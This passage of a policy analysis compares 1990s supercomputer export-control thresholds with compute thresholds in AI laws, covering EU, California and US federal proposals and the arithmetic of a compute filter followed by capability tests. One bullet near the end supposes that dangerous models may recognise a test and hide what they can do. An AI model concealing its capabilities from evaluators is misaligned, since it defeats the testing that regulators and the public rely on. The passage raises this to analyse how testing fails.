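| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 | President Clinton said no meaningful standard existed, but the law required controls |
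| January 2002 | 190,000 (from March) | Tier 3 | Servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach this level |

Official sources date the first two thresholds differently. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, dates the threshold of 195 to 1992 and the threshold of 1,500 to 1994. At a 1998 hearing, an auditor testified that 195 still applied in 1993 and rose to 1,500 "in February" (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). The two accounts agree if 195 lasted from 1992 until February 1994. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that in 1993 the US government announced a threshold of 2,000 under its supercomputer agreement with Japan, but Japan objected and would accept only 1,500. This is probably why the lower figure took effect.

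The government kept the 1996 thresholds for three and a half years, then announced five increases in the next two and a half. Between 1996 and 2002 the civilian threshold for tier 3 rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Each increase followed the market closely. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists Intel's forecasts that computers with four and eight of its next Pentium processors would reach 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS, just below the new thresholds of 6,500 and 12,300. A single Motorola G4 processor, on sale in October 1999, exceeded the old military threshold of 2,000.

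Officials raised the thresholds because they considered the newly exempt machines too common to control, not because they considered them harmless. The President's report of July 1999 concluded that computers at every level had significant military uses, and that no limit could separate out the harmless ones. Johnson (2000), testifying for the auditors, complained that the government had never clearly stated which security interests the thresholds protected.

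The last increase was poorly supported even as a judgement about the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) notes that the government justified it on the grounds that such computers were available. According to IT World Canada, the auditors called the decision "analytically weak" and found that only one of ten companies they surveyed had a system with 32 Itanium processors.

### The Stanford study's lower and upper bounds

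The 1996 thresholds relied heavily on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart published it in November 1995 as *Building on the Basics*. They set out to test three premises behind the controls: that some important military work required fast computers, that countries of concern could use the computers for that work, and that governments could keep the computers away from those countries. If any of these premises is false, refusing a licence achieves little.

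The third premise gave a lower bound for the threshold. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the study judged how controllable a computer was by its power, size and price, how easily a buyer could upgrade it, how many the manufacturer had sold, and whether it sold directly or through dealers. It considered a model uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, because customers began replacing their machines and the manufacturer lost track of the old ones. By this reasoning, computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995, and those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997.

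The first premise gave an upper bound. The researchers looked at the computers that American military programmes used and found many applications at about 7,000 MTOPS and others at 10,000 or more. A useful threshold therefore had to satisfy

highest uncontrollable level ≤ threshold ≤ lowest level needed for important military work

In 1995 the government could set a threshold between about 5,000 and 7,000. The study forecast that this gap would close by 1997, after which the government could hope to protect only the uses at 10,000 and above. If the uncontrollable level then doubled every 18 months, as chip performance did, it would pass 10,000 about nine months later.

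The upper bound was also less firm than it looked. The President's 1999 report noted that military laboratories tend to buy the fastest computer they can afford, whether or not a particular calculation needs it. A survey of their machines therefore shows how much computing power is sufficient for the work, but may overstate how much is necessary. Evidence from the training compute of today's AI models has the same limitation. If a model trained with 10^26 operations is dangerous, that amount is enough to produce a dangerous model, but another developer might need far less.

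### The auditors' criticism and the replies

GAO's 1998 audit made two main criticisms of the study. First, the study had no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. It said that the cost of controlling them had become intolerable but never estimated that cost, and its figure for how many machines were too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. Second, the researchers had not assessed whether countries of concern could put the computers to military use, although the departments had asked them to.

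Goodman told the auditors that the government did not collect the information needed for such an assessment. The study had reported the same and recommended collecting it. In 1998, the Commerce Department released a follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, who reported asking the security agencies again and receiving few answers. The researchers therefore had a good excuse for not providing the assessment, but the officials had a poor one for changing the thresholds without it.

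William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave some evidence on the first point at the 1998 hearing. Companies had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and hundreds above that. Buyers abroad could order some second-hand machines over the internet.

GAO replied that hardly anyone outside the United States made comparable computers, and that Japan and Germany had controls much like the American ones. Both sides could be right, because many of the computers in circulation were resold American machines. One agency commenting on the audit observed that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

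Two cases support Reinsch's view that controls leaked. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 or 17 IBM computers, which it installed at a nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million. American officials also found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute, which had allegedly bought it from a dealer in Hong Kong. Both countries later removed the computers. However, when the auditors asked, the agencies had no evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded exported machines past the threshold.

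Reinsch also disputed that weapons designers needed such computers. He said the United States had built the weapons in its arsenal with machines below 1,000 MTOPS, and good test data and manufacturing skill mattered more. Designers of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of the time, used a 958 MTOPS supercomputer.

A 1998 Energy Department study partly agreed. It found that personal computers were adequate for a country's first, simple nuclear weapons. Faster machines would help China more, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests, because China already had test data. India and Pakistan could also make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests in May 1998. A threshold of 7,000 MTOPS would therefore miss a new nuclear state entirely, as well as some of the help that computers could give India and Pakistan.

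### How clusters passed the threshold

By December 2000 the auditors had themselves concluded that the controls were ineffective, mainly because of clustering. A cluster is a network of ordinary computers that each work on part of the same calculation. The Stanford study had warned in 1995 that clustering would weaken the controls. Five years later, people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, while the threshold for a single computer was 28,000 MTOPS.

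The fastest mass-market processor of August 2000 was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so the ratings of about 20 of them would add up to 70,000. This sum overstates what a cluster can do, because the computers spend time dividing up the work and exchanging results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons, estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. But connecting the machines added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, and much of the software was free. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster.

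Clusters were harder to run than to build because staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, although countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour could manage this. Clusters were also poorly suited to calculations that cannot be split into parts that run at the same time, and too slow for some battlefield uses. A licence rule could still matter for the specialised supercomputers that do such work. Manufacturers sold only about 300 of these a year.

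Raising the threshold to 70,000 MTOPS would have matched the best clusters of 2000, but buyers could still have added more computers. The ratings would also have remained misleading. Government experts and manufacturers agreed that MTOPS was outdated because it did not account for new processor designs or clustering. A Commerce advisory committee considered counting processors, measuring power use or running a standard performance test, but these were also ways to rate a single machine and would not have stopped a buyer from connecting several.

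The Livermore analysis warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". The President's reports of 2000 mentioned clusters but omitted that they had already passed the new thresholds. The August report also discussed only 22 of the 172 military applications known to run on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO recommended that a panel of experts review the whole system. Commerce and Defense called this unnecessary, but GAO later recorded the recommendation as implemented.

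### From MTOPS to limits on individual chips

In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The new measure counts additions and multiplications on large decimal numbers, weighted by type of processor. It is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of these weighted operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson report the objection that any such change merely substitutes one measure of speed for another. American licence applications for computers must still state the adjusted peak performance, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026.

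The rules for AI chips use a different measure. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created two new categories, one for advanced chips and one for goods that contain them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* explains. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the purpose is to prevent or limit the development of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance.

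The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and data transfer with other chips. The chip designer Nvidia soon made versions of its chips for China with slower data transfer, and BIS removed the data transfer condition a year later. Berkeley Lab notes that the November 2023 amendments also extended the controls to countries beyond China.

The main measure is now total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Compute Law Blog gives the main limits:

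- 4,800 or more, whatever the size of the chip; or
- 1,600 or more, with a performance density (performance per square millimetre) of at least 5.92.

A second category covers chips with a performance rating between 2,400 and 4,800 and a performance density of at least 1.6. A rating of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion, which gives it a rating of nearly 16,000. The density limit is partly meant to address clustering, because it covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine to replace a large one.

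These limits initially repeated an old mistake by leaving out memory. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a rating of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 limit. According to *The H20 Problem*, from IFP, a think tank that wanted the government to block the chip's sale, the H20 runs a finished model 20 per cent faster than the banned H100. Running a model depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory. BIS began controlling advanced memory itself in December 2024.

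The government has since changed which sales it allows more than it has changed the limits. It required licences for the H20 in April 2025, then let sales resume that summer. In January 2026 it agreed to consider, case by case, applications to sell the more powerful H200 to China. A chip far above the 4,800 limit can therefore still reach a Chinese customer legally.

### What the licence records show about the signal

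Export records from the 1990s show how many licences officials approved and refused for computers above a threshold, both before and after it rose. The AI laws do not yet have a comparable record. In fiscal year 1995, the Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers and refused 1. In fiscal year 1997, after the thresholds had risen, it approved 42 and refused 6.

| Fiscal year | Approved | Refused | Refused, as a share of decisions |
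|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 395 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 1997 | 42 | 6 | 12.5% |

A decision in 1997 was about 50 times as likely to be a refusal as one made before the thresholds rose. Among all applications, including the many that never reached a decision, refusals rose about 22-fold, from 1 in 459 to 6 in 125. Refusal rates would rise like this if the higher thresholds had removed mostly routine sales from licensing. The evidence is limited, because there were only seven refusals and officials may also have become stricter. The records also do not show which sales below the new thresholds should have been refused. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies sold 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences, and the government knew little about how the buyers used them.

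Congress responded in November 1997 with what was in effect a reporting threshold. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. From then until August 1999, the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for export to sensitive countries. Only 141 of them, or 3.4 per cent, needed a licence, which GAO took as a sign of a possible military or weapons connection. The figure leaves out any sales officials refused, but it suggests a notification by itself was weak evidence about a buyer's intentions.

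The information in exporters' records was often poor too. One company listed a single dealer although it sold through several, and another gave "resale" as the purpose of some of its machines. American officials could visit a computer after delivery, but they could confirm only that it was there. To find out what it was computing, they would have needed experts and access to the buyer's data. This is the same problem of distinguishability that makes dual-use technology hard to inspect. By January 2002, about 700 inspections were overdue.

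### Denying machines and asking for information

The spread of fast computers is a close precedent for the spread of AI training. A fixed threshold covered more and more ordinary products, and lawmakers faced the same choice between reviewing many routine cases and raising the threshold, which would miss some dangerous ones. In both cases, a single number is a proxy for a capability that depends on other things, such as nuclear test data or the quality of a model's training data.

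Clustering has a less direct parallel under AI compute thresholds. The MTOPS rules rated each machine separately, so a buyer could stay within them by connecting several smaller machines. An AI law's threshold applies to the whole training run, so splitting the run between sites does not bring it below the threshold. Distilling or further training someone else's model is a closer equivalent to clustering.

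The export controls also had a different aim, which was to deny computers to foreign buyers. Denial fails when buyers can get the same capability another way. Suppose ten foreign laboratories want the performance of a controlled computer, and nine of them can build a cluster with the same performance. Refusing all ten a licence stops only one, while the manufacturer loses ten sales.

A reporting threshold only requires a country's own developers to provide information. If ten developers train dangerous models and four stay below the threshold, an authority can still learn about the other six. This helps officials who want to know what the leading companies are doing or to prepare defences. It helps much less if one hidden model could cause a catastrophe, and reporting does not stop even the six who report. The failure of the export thresholds is therefore stronger evidence against a worldwide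 cap on training, such as MIRI's, than against the reporting duties in Europe and the American states.

The difference also affects when a government should raise a threshold. If anyone can assemble a 28,000 MTOPS computer from ordinary parts, refusing to sell one achieves little, even if it is useful for designing weapons. It was therefore reasonable to relax the export rules once such computers were widely available. Wide availability is a weaker reason to raise a reporting threshold, because a government may still want to know who has a dangerous capability even when it can no longer stop them from getting it. The better reason is that officials receive so many reports of harmless cases that they no longer read them.

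## Fixed, moving, developer-based and combined thresholds compared

Lawmakers can respond to cheaper computing and better training methods by leaving a compute threshold where it is, moving it up or down, tying it to the largest training run so far, or adding conditions about the developer. They can also use compute only to decide which models to test. These designs differ in their hit rates and false-alarm rates, in whether a developer can tell before training that a rule will apply, and in who can check afterwards.

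| Design | Rate it improves | Rate it worsens | Can a developer know in advance? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Neither | Both, as computing gets cheaper and training more efficient | Yes | Anyone with records of chips and running time |
| Threshold raised by regulators | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Yes, until the next revision | As above |
| Relative threshold | Keeps the false-alarm rate fairly steady | Hit rate for older dangers | Only if an authority announces the figure before training | As above, but somebody must also know the largest run |
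| Threshold lowered as efficiency improves | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Yes, until the next revision | As above, with more and smaller runs to find |
| Developer-based threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate for small, secretive and state developers | Mostly, from its own accounts | Financial auditors, but not for a secret state project |
| Compute filter, then capability tests | False-alarm rate | Hit rate, because tests miss some models | Yes for the filter, no for the test result | Testers with access to the model |

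### Leaving, raising or lowering the threshold

In the last version of the thousand-developer example, 5 of the 10 dangerous models and 200 of the 990 others were above the threshold. Suppose 2 dangerous models and 20 others would be above a threshold ten times higher, and 9 dangerous models and 500 others above one ten times lower.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Dangerous among those above |
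|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | 20% | 2% | 9.9 | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Unchanged | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 5 of 205 (2%) |
| Ten times lower | 90% | 51% | 1.8 | 9 of 509 (2%) |

Crossing the highest threshold is the strongest evidence of danger, but 8 of the 10 dangerous models are below it. The best threshold for a reporting rule depends on how much harm a report prevents. Moving from the highest threshold to the unchanged one adds 183 reports and 3 dangerous models, or 61 additional reports per additional dangerous model. Moving from the unchanged threshold to the lowest adds 304 reports and 4 dangerous models, or 76 reports per model.

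If a report imposes a burden of 1 unit and prevents 50 units of harm when the model is dangerous, as in the earlier example, the authority should raise the threshold, but if the report prevents 100 units, the authority should lower it. Two officials who agree about every rate in the table could therefore still want to move the threshold in opposite directions.

LawAI (2025), a research institute that commented on the draft of California's report on frontier AI, argues that because thresholds can cover too much or too little, laws need a way to update them. It found that the final draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, largely lacked a way to do this.

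A fixed threshold is still the easiest for developers to plan around, since a company can budget for a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and know it will stay below 10^26. This certainty also helps a company that wants to avoid reporting.

### Relative thresholds

A relative threshold might be one tenth of the largest training run so far. Grok 4 is the largest known run, so the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations. The number of reports would stay manageable, since Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. But a model can become exempt without becoming any safer. A developer who builds a model in 2028 with the dangerous abilities of a 2026 model may not have to report it, because the largest runs will have grown.

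By contrast, a threshold lowered to match improving methods continues to cover a given level of ability, but the number of reports keeps growing. The table starts both thresholds at the same figure. It assumes that the largest run grows fourfold a year and that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the slowest of the estimates mentioned earlier.

| Years from the start | Relative threshold | Threshold that follows a fixed capability |
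|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^24 |

After two years, one threshold is 144 times the other. A single threshold cannot both limit reports to the newest models and keep covering older dangers, so a legislature that wanted both would need two, with a very light duty at the lower one.

A relative threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which leading companies seldom publish. An authority could collect the figure in confidence, but if it published a threshold set at one tenth of that figure, anyone could calculate the original by multiplying by ten. Rounding the threshold would conceal the exact figure. Using only published figures would avoid the problem, but a threshold based on Grok 4 would have stayed the same for over a year while models became much more capable.

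One company's decisions would affect other developers' duties too. If a single developer did a training run of 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and probably exempt nearly all its competitors. Developers halfway through long runs might not know whether they had to report. An authority could remove this uncertainty by announcing a threshold each January for all runs begun that year.

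The comparison with the leaders can use performance instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This would cover efficiently trained and distilled models that a compute threshold misses. It would also cover the best open-weight models, which are about four months behind on Epoch's general index. But a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered until it had tested the finished version, and the result would depend on the choice of test.

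### Who may change the number

The EU and California have chosen different ways to revise their thresholds, and American proposals for a federal law add others.

| Law or proposal | Who reviews the threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology, every year from 2027 | The state legislature |
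| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Secretary of Energy | Congress, by joint resolution |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | A federal agency, at least once a year | Not settled in detail |

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper hardware is usually given as a reason to raise it, because it brings in more developers. The Parliament and the member governments have three months to object to a change, and can extend this by another three. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to dangerous models below the threshold, which the Commission can then designate individually.

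California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. The statute requires it to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. The first two preferences favour compute over capability tests. None of the three directly concerns how many of the dangerous models a definition covers, although the department must also consider technical developments and the scientific literature.

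The Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. Requiring approval guards against an official extending or shrinking the rules for political reasons, but it makes the definition slow to change.

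Delay has a measurable cost. If the compute needed for a capability falls g-fold a year and a revision takes d years, the threshold will be out of date by a factor of

g^d

A one-year delay in updating the threshold leaves it three times too high at the slowest estimate of progress and 16 times too high at one of the faster estimates. A fast update can also be a poor one, as the last MTOPS increase showed.

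### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that lawmakers should stop trying to define dangerous models and regulate large AI developers. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their risky products change too quickly for product-by-product rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a rule based on one model's training compute to date quickly, and doubt that regulators would find it easy to update. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office.)

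GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 support the case for developer-based thresholds, because a threshold on OpenAI's research spending would have covered both models, regardless of which used more compute. It would also have covered experiments and internal models, which now use much of companies' computing power. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to examine a whole company, because risk also depends on its security, hardware and how it makes decisions.

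A company usually knows its revenue and spending in advance, and accountants already check them. The details can still cause disputes. Google, for example, would have to decide how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI. California avoids this by counting a developer's total revenue, but then the oil company Aramco would count as a large AI developer as soon as it trained a big enough model. Money thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic (2026) would adjust its revenue figure for inflation, but that does not account for the industry's growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion to more than $20 billion between 2024 and 2025.

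The main weakness of developer-based thresholds is that danger does not always come from large companies. At 2026 prices, DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations would cost a little over $1 million, so a small company could train a similar model without approaching any of the proposed spending thresholds. Someone who steals or downloads a model spends even less. A government laboratory may have no revenue and a secret budget, but satellites can at least photograph the power lines of a large computing cluster. Developer-based thresholds are therefore better suited to domestic rules for known companies than to a treaty or a search for hidden projects.

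### "And" and "or"

Most American laws and bills combine a compute condition with a money condition. Whether they join the two with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers they set. Suppose that 34 of the thousand developers spend enough on AI research to meet a money condition, and that 4 of those 34 have dangerous models. Three of the 4 also meet the compute condition, as do 20 of the other 30.

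| Developers covered | Dangerous | Others | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough compute | 5 | 200 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Enough money | 4 | 30 | 40% | 3% | 13 |
| Both | 3 | 20 | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| At least one | 6 | 210 | 60% | 21% | 2.8 |

Joining the conditions with "and" cannot increase the hit rate, and joining them with "or" cannot reduce it. The money condition does well here because the example assumes the largest spenders are more likely to have dangerous models. That assumption is plausible for new abilities but less so for older ones.

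The state laws join compute and revenue with "and" only for their more expensive duties. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes them as follows:

- Developers above 10^26 operations publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- Large developers also publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit. The post gives their thresholds as $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
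- Very large developers, at $5 billion and $10 billion, must also retain a licensed outside body for continuing assessment. There are about five of them.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, included a revenue threshold in its definition of a frontier developer. The LessWrong post objects that a rich laboratory with no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government. Adding a spending condition solves this problem only if developers can meet it instead of the revenue condition.

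### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's bill and called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations an "acceptable starting point", but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. In June 2026 the company proposed a federal framework with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth as high. A developer that trained a model above this threshold would be covered only if it also met one of two money conditions: yearly AI revenue of over $500 million, or yearly AI research and development spending of over $1 billion. Anthropic added that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

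Politico published a leaked draft bill from Anthropic on 16 October 2026 that would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit outside evaluators. David Sacks, who chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objected the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

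On 30 November Sacks returned to the subject, arguing that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs of the rules more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

If compute were the only condition, Sacks would be largely right. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $3.5 million in 2026, which many start-ups can afford. Some compliance costs are also about the same for companies of any size. If writing a safety framework and paying evaluators cost $2 million a year, that would be 10 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 million and 0.4 per cent for one earning $500 million.

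The money conditions in Anthropic's framework would remove most of this problem. A start-up that spent $3.5 million on a training run would not be covered until its AI revenue passed $500 million or its research spending passed $1 billion. This answers Sacks only if the bill contains the same conditions. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), attributes the conditions only to the framework and does not specify whether the bill includes them. Sacks's word "eventually" fits the bill with or without these conditions, since a successful start-up could pass $500 million in revenue while still far behind the leaders.

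Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the bill, saying it translated the framework into legislative language but did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes his reply at length. In it, Cimino responds to criticisms that the bill overrides too much state law, makes it too hard to block a model, sets the level of harm too high and takes too little account of the summer's incidents. None of these criticisms concerns the compute threshold, and the "risk thresholds" he discusses are numbers of casualties and dollars of damage.

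Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from people who thought the bill was too weak. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to rewrite part of the bill.

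Sacks's estimate of 10^27 operations is plausible but unconfirmed, since the largest known run is half that size. A model trained with far less compute than the largest run can still be capable. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year since late 2023, a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 is about as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 in late 2023, roughly 13 times the training compute of GPT-4. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only two released models will exceed 10^27 operations by the end of 2026. A threshold at that level could miss some of the most capable models, even from OpenAI and Anthropic, if those companies have put their computing power into reasoning training and experiments.

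In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the frontier by their market share, revenue growth and model capability, rather than by compute. He objected to evaluators policing competitors that were not at the frontier. Market share and revenue growth describe companies, so his position is closer to a developer-based threshold than to a compute threshold of 10^27, and the money conditions would meet much of his concern.

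The number also matters less if an agency can change it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found the power to make rules "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's bill and very strong in the FRONTIER Act. He acknowledged that there may be good reason for limiting that power, because a hostile president could use it against a company he disliked. But if an agency cannot revise the threshold, correcting it will take another act of Congress.

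### A compute filter followed by capability tests

In Anthropic's bill, exceeding the threshold would lead to outside evaluation, not directly to a restriction. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if the model threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Compute therefore serves as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

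In the earlier example, a test with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent narrowed 9 dangerous models and 200 others above the threshold to about 8 and 10, so about 45 per cent of the flagged models were dangerous. The rates for the two stages together are

combined hit rate = 90% × 90% = 81%

combined false-alarm rate = 20.2% × 5% ≈ 1%

The likelihood ratio is about 80, which equals the ratio for the threshold (about 4.5) multiplied by the ratio for the test (18).

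Testing all 1,000 models without a filter would flag 9 dangerous ones and about 50 others, so only 15 per cent of the flagged models would be dangerous. The filter avoids 791 tests and about 40 false alarms, but leaves one dangerous model below the threshold untested. The filter works less well once efficient training has moved half the dangerous models below the threshold. The test then flags 4 or 5 dangerous models and 10 others, so 31 per cent of the flagged models are dangerous. That is too few to justify a restriction that is worthwhile only when more than 40 per cent are dangerous.

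Even at 45 per cent, restricting the 18 flagged models would prevent about 810 units of harm at a cost of about 724, a net gain of only 86. With 209 tests, that gain covers the cost of testing only if each test costs less than about 0.4 units. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise the gain to about 406 units, or nearly 2 per test. A government with money to spend on testing might therefore do better to examine flagged models more carefully than to test more models.

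Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the threshold and the test err independently. Among harmless models, those that cross the threshold must be no more likely to fail the test than those that do not, and among dangerous models, those that cross must be no easier or harder to detect. There are several reasons why this could be false:

- Harmless models above the threshold usually know more than smaller ones, so they may answer more questions about dangerous biology correctly without being able to help an attacker. If their false-alarm rate were 15 per cent instead of 5, the test would flag 30 of them, and only 21 per cent of flagged models would be dangerous.
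- Dangerous models above the threshold may be better at recognising a test and hiding what they can do. If the test detected only 60 per cent of them, 35 per cent of flagged models would be dangerous.
- A developer who understates its training compute may also look for a lenient evaluator, so the same dishonesty could defeat both stages.

Measuring the test's error rates on models above the threshold would avoid the first two problems, but there are few such models and no agreed list of which are dangerous. To reduce the third, Anthropic's framework would have agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign them at random. CNA reports that the draft bill would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result.

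Some critics reject case-by-case testing. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed assessing risks before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and letting government block unsafe models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project replied that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They warned that companies could continue dangerous work with official approval (Common Dreams, 2026).

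The example supports part of their warning. About 191 of the 209 tested models pass, and on average 0.9 of these, or 0.5 per cent, are dangerous. Of the 791 untested models below the threshold, 0.1 per cent are dangerous. A model that passes is therefore nearly four times as likely to be dangerous as an untested one, so passing should not exempt its developer from reporting.
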